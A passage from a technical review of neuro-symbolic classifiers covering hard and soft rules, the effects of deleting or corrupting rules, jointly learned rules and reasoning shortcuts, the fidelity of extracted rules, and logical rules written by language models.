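Adding a penalty during training has a different drawback, because it favours models that rarely break the rule over models that are right. Wang and colleagues prove that the penalty raises the lowest achievable error by at most its weight times the difference between the best unpenalised model's violation rate and the lowest possible rate. If a perfect model breaks the rule in 2% of cases, the lowest possible rate is zero and the weight is 0.5, the penalty could raise error by up to one percentage point.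 It can raise error even if the rule has no exceptions, when no available network is both as accurate and as compliant as possible.

### Deleting and corrupting rules on purpose

Song and Hoehndorf deleted rules step by step from a classifier that learns handwritten digits from their sums. Besides the addition rule, the classifier had rules that each image shows exactly one digit, that digits are either even or odd, and that the smaller digit in each pair comes first. The last rule was soft, and true only because the researchers had arranged the pairs that way.

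| Rules besides addition | Labels (F1) | Predicates (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| One digit per image, parity, order | 0.988 | 0.498 |
| One digit per image, parity | 0.986 | 0.260 |
| One digit per image | 0.986 | 0.211 |
| None | 0.986 | 0.222 |

Nearly all of the loss came from deleting the order rule, the only one that helps tell the two digits apart. The later differences are within the variation between runs. The label score hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only the labels would not have noticed the deletion.

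In another test, they deleted soft rules at random and scored the digits that the classifier chose after combining the network's probabilities, the predicted sum and the remaining rules. The score started at 0.915 and fell gradually as they deleted more rules. They also added a false rule that favoured a shortcut, and the classifier moved further towards the shortcut as they increased the rule's weight.

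Their theory covers only the gradual decline. If a change to the soft rules alters the total penalty on every combination by at most ε, the logarithm of each combination's probability under the rules changes by at most 2ε (at the strength they used). For ε = 0.1, each probability changes by a factor of at most 1.22. A false rule with a large weight makes ε large, and the bound becomes too loose to be useful. Hard rules have no such bound, since a single mistaken one can reduce the probability of the true combination to zero.

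In another of their experiments, the network had to read three bits, a, b and d, from a label that is 1 if d is 0 or if a and b are both 1. An additional rule required a to be 0 and forbade b and d from both being 1, but 20% of the training examples broke it. As a hard constraint, the rule permitted only 000, 001 and 010. These can produce both labels, so the classifier still got 99.97% of the labels right, but its predicate score was 0.520. Two other methods scored about 0.78 without the rule. The soft version also scored 0.78, so softening the rule prevented the damage but added no measurable benefit.

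On the six-predicate driving data, the predicate score was 0.332 without traffic rules, 0.362 with soft rules, and only 0.336 when the same rules were hard.

Basciano and colleagues retrained their system on subsets of its twelve relations and measured how well it ranked altered aircraft records above intact ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.535 with one relation to 0.723 with all twelve, and each added relation contributed less than the one before. The score was closely related to the share of alterations that changed a field used by at least one relation. An ordinary neural network given the same relations as inputs improved from 0.540 to 0.706, so most of the gain came from the knowledge rather than its logical form.

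Removing a single relation never improved detection. Detection worsened most when the relation for the aircraft's range or the one for its lift in cruise was removed, but these two also caused most of the false violations in intact records. Both rely on approximations. The lift relation, for example, uses the maximum take-off mass, although an aircraft in cruise has already burned some of its fuel. Deleting the relations that caused the most false violations would therefore have removed the most useful ones.

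Corrupting data can make performance drop much more abruptly than deleting rules does. In *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025), a program had to infer which operation connects the observed facts. Its performance held steady as noise in those facts increased, then collapsed between noise levels of 0.5 and 0.7 for addition and exclusive-or, and between 0.7 and 0.8 for multiplication.

### Rules that training can revise

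KBANN, an early system that turned rules into network connections, used its rules as a starting point that training could revise. Towell and Shavlik gave each fact an input unit, each intermediate conclusion a hidden unit and each final conclusion an output unit, and set the weights so that the network initially gave the same answers as the rules. They then added inputs that an expert considered relevant but the rules omitted, and filled in the missing connections with weights of zero. Finally, they changed all the weights slightly at random and trained the network on labelled examples.

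Training on examples can repair an incomplete rule. For instance, a "stop" unit might have weights of 4 from both "pedestrian" and "red light", and a bias of 2, which the unit subtracts from its total input. A red light alone gives 4 − 2 = 2, which the sigmoid function turns into 0.88. With neither present, the output is 0.12. If we add an input for a police officer waving cars through, with an initial weight of zero, examples of cars passing a red light on an officer's signal might lower this weight to −6, which reduces the output for such scenes to 0.02. The network has then learned an exception missing from the original rule. But the output for a pedestrian next to a waving officer is also 0.02, and training won't correct this unless the examples include such scenes.

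Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two molecular biology problems. One was finding splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches of a gene that cells cut out when making a protein. *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences* (Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik, 1990) describes the starting rules for this task as "roughly-correct". The 1994 paper reports that KBANN classified new examples better than a wide range of learning systems and several methods that biologists had proposed, and that it still benefited from rules containing a good deal of misinformation.

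However, the trained network no longer follows the rules that people reviewed. Giunchiglia and colleagues note in their survey that KBANN often corrupts its initial rules and does poorly when many rules are missing. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik extracted readable rules from the trained network, and these were almost as accurate as the network. An auditor can read the extracted rules but has to review them again after every training run. A system in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) also has one hidden unit per rule and weights that training can change.

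Training can also adjust a rule's tolerance without changing its content. Basciano and colleagues' system learns from real aircraft how far a record may deviate from each relation. This raised its detection score from 0.907 to 0.979 on test aircraft, and from 0.845 to 0.934 on a class of aircraft absent from training.

*Π-NeSy* (Baaj and Marquis, 2025) gives every rule two numbers, r and s, based on possibility theory, which grades how possible an outcome is from 0 to 1. The rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop" is certain to degree 1 − r, and its converse, "if there is neither, don't stop", is certain to degree 1 − s. A high r allows for exceptions such as the police officer, and a high s allows for missing reasons such as the ambulance. With r = 0.1 and s = 0.4, "go" remains possible to degree 0.1 at a red light, and "stop" remains possible to degree 0.4 when there is no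 pedestrian or red light.

Baaj and Marquis's method learns both numbers by solving equations built from the training examples. If the equations have no solution, it calculates how much the data would have to change to agree with the rules, which measures the conflict between them. They tested the system on digit sums and Sudoku, where the rules have no exceptions, so the results provide little evidence of how well it handles uncertain rules.

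Abductive learning normally revises the predicates and keeps the rules. If the network correctly detects a red light but the label is "go" because an officer is waving traffic through, the program changes the training target to "no red light". *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) warns that later rounds of training can reinforce such wrong targets. The position survey *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) proposes revising the knowledge base as well, by finding conflicts within it and resolving them step by step.

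### Finding exceptions and maintaining the rules

Song and Hoehndorf kept an expert rule for the driving data only if fewer than 5% of the annotated images broke it. No rule for the 21 original predicates passed this check, so they trained that version without any. A 5% limit would be too high for hard rules, since it allows up to 49 exceptions in 1,000 cases, and 19 were almost enough to cancel the gain in the example above. But Song and Hoehndorf made expert rules soft and used hard constraints only for facts guaranteed by how the data were made.

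Such a check can miss rare exceptions. If one case in 1,000 is an exception, an auditor needs about 3,000 annotated cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one. It is more efficient to review the cases where a rule overrules the network. In the earlier example, there are 59 such cases, including 19 of the 20 exceptions. This works only if the developers kept the network's original outputs and did not train the network to avoid violating the rule.

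Auditors can also construct a case that breaks a rule and ask an expert whether the case is acceptable. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (2025) uses the answers to update the probability that each rule is correct. Suppose a rule has a 0.6 probability of being correct, and an expert would accept the case 10% of the time if the rule were correct and 50% of the time if it were not. If the expert accepts the case, the probability that the rule is correct falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.20), or about 0.23.

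None of these checks finds missing rules. Someone has to find those by collecting wrong outputs that broke no rule and asking which ones a person could have rejected without seeing the input.

Both experts and engineers have to maintain the rules. A traffic expert can judge whether an officer's signal overrides a red light, but an engineer has to work out how the new exception interacts with the existing rules. Towell and Shavlik point out that as these interactions multiply, all the effects of changing one rule become difficult to predict. NeurASP makes some edits easier by supporting default rules, such as "stop at a red light unless there is a known exception", which let engineers add exceptions without rewriting the main rule. But the classifier can apply the officer exception only if it can detect the officer's signal, which requires a new predicate and usually new annotations.

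## Rules that are themselves learned

Writing and maintaining rules takes experts, so some systems learn the rules from the same labels they use to learn the predicates. This removes a safeguard, because training can fit a learned rule to a faulty predicate but cannot change a hand-written rule. The learned rule and the predicate can then both be wrong even when every predicted label is right.

Take the ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, and suppose that it learns both its rule and its predicates from images labelled with the right decision. The correct rule is (Pedestrian ∨ (Red ∧ ¬Emergency)) ↔ Stop. If the output named "red light" detects pedestrians and the one named "pedestrian" detects red lights, training produces

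(Red ∨ (Pedestrian ∧ ¬Emergency)) ↔ Stop

The two errors cancel out in every scene. The emergency images would have exposed the swap if the correct rule had been fixed, but they don't when the rule is learned. An auditor who reads the learned rule will wrongly conclude that the ambulance drives at pedestrians in an emergency. If the auditor then replaces the learned rule with the correct one, the ambulance will start doing so.

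### Joint reasoning shortcuts

Learned predicates have no names until someone compares them with annotated images. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) therefore does not count a swap like the ambulance's as a failure, since exchanging the two names corrects both the rule and the predicates.

Their definition uses the map α from true to reported predicates and the function β from reported predicates to labels, which is now learned too. The pair has the intended semantics if it meets two conditions:

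- α gives the true predicates, except that it may reorder them or relabel each one's values one-to-one, for example by exchanging "yes" and "no".
- β reverses those changes and then applies the correct rule.

A joint reasoning shortcut is any other pair that predicts the training labels as well as possible.

In the main example, a classifier labels the sum of two handwritten digits as odd or even. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never even-odd. A network can output 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even one, and learn to subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct labels for the three kinds of training pair: 0, 0 and 1. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which is not a possible label. No renaming can correct this, because the network has merged ten digits into two values and the rule it learned is subtraction.

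For the driving rule Pedestrian ∨ Red, there are 27 label-preserving maps when the rule is fixed and 108 when it is learned. An unrestricted network can report any of four combinations for a scene with neither a pedestrian nor a red light, and any of the other three for each of the three scenes that require stopping. A learned rule can attach the right decision to each combination, so all 4 × 3³ = 108 maps preserve the labels. Only eight of them have the intended semantics, allowing for the two predicates to be in either order and for each to be inverted or not.

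For the odd-or-even task with four digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 63 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 111,000 joint shortcuts when the rule is learned too. Most of the joint shortcuts differ only in what the rule does with values that the network never outputs. Without these duplicates, about 127 remain. With eight digits, the counts are about 262,000 for a fixed rule and 4.2 million for a learned one.

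The earlier theorem for fixed rules has a counterpart for learned rules, under the same assumptions about the data and the inference layer. If the task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every classifier that maximises the likelihood of the labels has the intended semantics, although someone still has to name the predicates afterwards.

### Experiments with learned rules

Bortolotti and colleagues compared DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule, with systems that learned their rules. One was a concept bottleneck model without predicate annotations. Another, introduced in *Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022), stores its rule as a truth table. Its developers believed it was the first system to learn predicates and rules at the same time.

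To score the predicates, the researchers first matched the network's outputs to the annotations as well as possible. To score a learned rule, they gave it the annotated predicates and checked the resulting labels. "Coloured objects" is a task with three classes of computer-generated scene. All scores except collapse are F1 scores from 0 to 1:

| Task | Classifier | Labels | Predicates | Collapse | Rule |
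|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sum | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Fixed |
| Digit sum | Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Digit sum | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Odd or even sum | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | Fixed |
| Odd or even sum | Concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Odd or even sum | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
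| Coloured objects | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.57 | Fixed |
| Coloured objects | Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.88 | Fixed |
| BDD-OIA | Concept bottleneck | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

The digit sum has no shortcuts when the same network reads each digit separately, and both systems learned addition from the data in that setting. On the odd-or-even task, Deep Symbolic Learning used only two of the ten digit values. The rules both systems learned for this task did about as well as guessing when given the true digits. The driving result is weaker evidence of joint shortcuts because neither classifier predicted the labels well.

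In another experiment, the concept bottleneck model's training data contained no even-odd pairs. The model scored 0.99 on familiar kinds of pair and 0.01 on even-odd pairs. Training the rule directly on true digits and labels did not help, because the network still predicted the wrong digits. Annotating every digit raised the score on even-odd pairs only to 0.40, so even complete predicate annotations did not ensure a correct rule. Combining the two methods raised it to 0.97.

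Reconstruction, entropy and contrastive learning did not improve the predicates or the rule on the odd-or-even task, even when combined, although contrastive learning did reduce collapse.

### Four ways to learn rules

What a person can inspect depends on how the system represents its rules.

**A learned layer over predicates.** Concept bottleneck models usually have a weight for each predicate and label, so a person can read the weights as reasons for and against each label. Such a layer cannot represent digit addition, so Bortolotti and colleagues gave theirs a weight for each pair of digit values. A truth table can represent any rule, but it grows quickly with the number of predicates. Two digits need 100 rows, while the 21 predicates of the driving dataset BDD-OIA need about 2.1 million. The researchers left Deep Symbolic Learning out of the driving experiment because its tables required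 too much memory.

In **differentiable rule induction**, a program gives candidate rules or conditions adjustable weights and trains the weights by gradient descent. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) describes two earlier systems, ∂ILP and αILP, that start from symbols recognised by a pretrained network. A person can read the rules once the program has discarded the small weights. In the method of *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026), a rule contains every condition whose weight exceeds a threshold. If "go" has weights of 0.5 for a green light, 0.4 for a clear road and 0.1 for a moving car ahead, a threshold of 0.3 gives the rule "go if the light is green and the road is clear", which omits the moving-car condition even though it still affects the network.

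**Inductive logic programming** starts with background facts, examples in which a conclusion is true and examples in which it is false. It searches for rules that derive the conclusion in the true examples but not in the false ones. From facts about what each street scene contains, it might find "stop if there is a pedestrian" and "stop if there is a red light". *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) extends this to uncertain predicates and reports that its system reliably recovers the correct rules from noisy synthetic data. Those predicates already had a meaning, but other systems invent their own. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) notes that the developers of IVNTR, one such robotics system, found its predicates hard to interpret because they are neural networks.

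After a network has been trained without rules, a second program can look for rules that describe it. NeSyViT, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reviews, removes the last layer of an image classifier, learns rules over the remaining outputs and names the predicates automatically. One of its rules classifies an image as a bathroom if it shows no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. This rule may separate the rooms in one dataset, but a garden also meets its condition. An expert would be unlikely to write this rule, even though it is easy to read.

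### How faithful extracted rules are

Extracted rules are useful for auditing only if they describe the network's actual behaviour. Fidelity measures this as the share of inputs on which the rules and the network produce the same output.

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) turns individual neurons into predicates. For each class, it selects neurons that are more active on that class than on others, and sets the threshold that best separates that class from the rest. Each pattern of active and inactive neurons among the training examples becomes a clause, and a decision tree shortens the result. A final step links the neurons to the input, for example by masking a word and checking whether a predicate switches off.

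On four small datasets, these rules agreed with the network in 90.3% to 92.7% of cases, using about 4 to 11 clauses each. At 92% agreement, the rules are wrong about roughly one in twelve of the network's decisions. None of the four extraction methods compared exceeded 94.7% on any dataset.

They also tried a language model with 66 million parameters that classifies the emotion of tweets. Rules over the neurons in its last layer were 80.58% accurate, compared with 80.59% for the network. The rules and the network could still disagree on as many as 39% of the tweets if they made their errors on different ones. The rules also have more than 100 clauses about neurons. When the researchers translated the predicates for sadness into words such as "sad" and "lost", the F1 score for that class was 0.499. This was better than the 0.297 of a standard emotion dictionary, but the translated rules are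 still far from a full account of the network.

Rules can be more accurate than the network they are meant to explain. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026), an image classifier was right on 39.0% of artificial images, while the labels implied by the selected rules were right on 85.3%. The rules therefore contradicted the network on at least 46% of the images. They may be good rules for the task, but an auditor cannot use them to predict this network's mistakes. In the same study, label accuracy was a poor guide to whether the method would find the right rule. Two versions of one network both exceeded 94% accuracy, but the method selected the correct rule for 93.7% of images with one and 54.0% with the other.

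Fidelity on test data also does not show whether a rule matches the network on other inputs. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that deciding whether a rule holds for every input is coNP-complete for a common type of network, so no known method can always confirm a correct rule quickly.

Some designs avoid the problem by making the rule part of the network. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) uses Gödel logic, the fuzzy logic in which "or" is the maximum and "and" the minimum. With these operations, rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 gives the same answer as rounding the output, so a person can extract the exact rule from the network at any point in training. In product logic, the two answers can differ. Its "or" of two 0.4 inputs is 0.64, which rounds to 1, but rounding the inputs first gives 0. The network performed somewhat worse than ordinary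 neural networks, with an average F1 score of 0.85 compared with 0.89 on twelve tabular datasets.

The extracted rule is exact only for the logical part of the network, and the predicates it uses may still be wrong. Bizzaro and Daniele tested this by training a network on tic-tac-toe boards made of handwritten digits, with labels only for whether X had won. The network had three unnamed outputs per square, which they named afterwards by checking which digits activated them. In 4 of 30 runs, the network found the exact formula, which lists the eight winning lines.

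### Fixing some rules and learning the rest

In Logic of Hypotheses, a programmer can also write part of a formula and give a list of options for the rest. Training then picks one option from each list. For example,

Stop ↔ Pedestrian ∨ [Red, Green]

fixes one reason for stopping and leaves the other open. Whatever training picks, the car stops when the pedestrian predicate fires. The guarantee depends on the connective. If the learned part followed "and" instead of "or", a bad choice could keep the car moving despite a detected pedestrian.

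The guarantee also covers only the rule that is fixed. Bizzaro and Daniele tested their system on an invented task, predicting wildfire risk from a simulated aerial image and seven facts such as wind and humidity. The risk is high if there is fuel, the conditions are dry and something could start a fire. If the rule requiring fuel is fixed, the classifier can never report a high risk unless its predicates indicate fuel. But a mistake in the learned rules can still make it miss a high risk or report one in wet conditions.

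Fixing a rule also limits which errors the learned part can make. In the driving example, suppose that "stop if there is a pedestrian" is fixed and training decides what happens when the pedestrian predicate is false. A scene with neither a pedestrian nor a red light can then be assigned only two of the four combinations of predicate values, so the number of label-preserving maps falls from 108 to 2 × 3³ = 54. With the whole rule fixed, it is 27. Pedestrians and red lights can still be swapped in all three cases, so fixing the rule does not guarantee that its pedestrian predicate means "pedestrian".

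In the wildfire experiment, classifiers with more prior knowledge performed better. But the test was favourable, because the fixed rules were correct and the right versions of the missing rules were always among the options. A mistaken fixed rule could do more damage, because no learned addition can override it. Training would distort the predicates instead, as it does when every rule is fixed.

### Rules written by language models

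A language model can translate a written description into a logical rule before training starts. The rule then stays fixed during training, so people can review it in advance, but it cannot adapt to faulty predicates.

In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 tasks, including ROAD-R and BDD-OIA. They gave each model a description of the rules and the name and meaning of every variable, then compared the outputs allowed by the formula it wrote with those allowed by the correct formula. The best of eleven open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 score of 0.786, and 7.8% of its formulas had syntax errors. The worst scored 0.040. More detailed descriptions raised the average across all models from 0.330 to 0.455, so the user still needs to know the rules well.

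With the most favourable settings, gpt-oss-120b wrote an exactly correct formula for 16 of the 18 tasks. Its formula for ROAD-R allowed 3% more combinations than the correct one, and its formula for routes on Warcraft maps allowed 75% more. One smaller model failed to produce a usable formula for six tasks, and another failed for seven.

Classifiers trained with the generated formulas were usually about as accurate as those trained with the originals. On ROAD-R, where the generated rules were faulty, the F1 score fell from 0.31 to 0.22. But it also fell by 0.07 and 0.08 on two other tasks where the generated formula was exactly right, so the drop on ROAD-R is weak evidence that the faulty rules did harm.

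In *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026) had language models repair a set of rules for answering questions about images. They started with 56 to 72 hand-written rules, deleted every rule that mentioned one operation, and gave the model up to ten examples that the remaining rules could not answer. A solver checked each proposed rule for syntax errors, wrong answers and conflicts with earlier examples, and the model could revise its proposal.

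Gemini 3 Pro restored average accuracy to between 98.5% and 100% on three datasets, and LLaMA 3 to between 87% and 94%. These figures measure only how well the models wrote rules, because the program received a correct description of every image. The solver's checks were necessary because some proposed rules were wrong. One rule for verifying an object's attribute, for example, also required the object to be burnt. GPT-4o often added unnecessary rules, in one case almost nine on average, which gives a reviewer more to read.

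Neither study had people review the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues say that users can inspect and correct the generated formulas, but their check compares each formula with an expert's, so a user without an expert could not run it. The models' faulty formulas more often allowed invalid outputs than excluded valid ones. Reviewers may often miss this kind of mistake, since participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment usually did not notice when a formula allowed a losing plan.

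Human review may be least reliable for the rules that language models are most likely to get wrong. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that some models match human accuracy at learning logical rules from examples. People and models both did best on rules in propositional logic and much worse on more complex ones.
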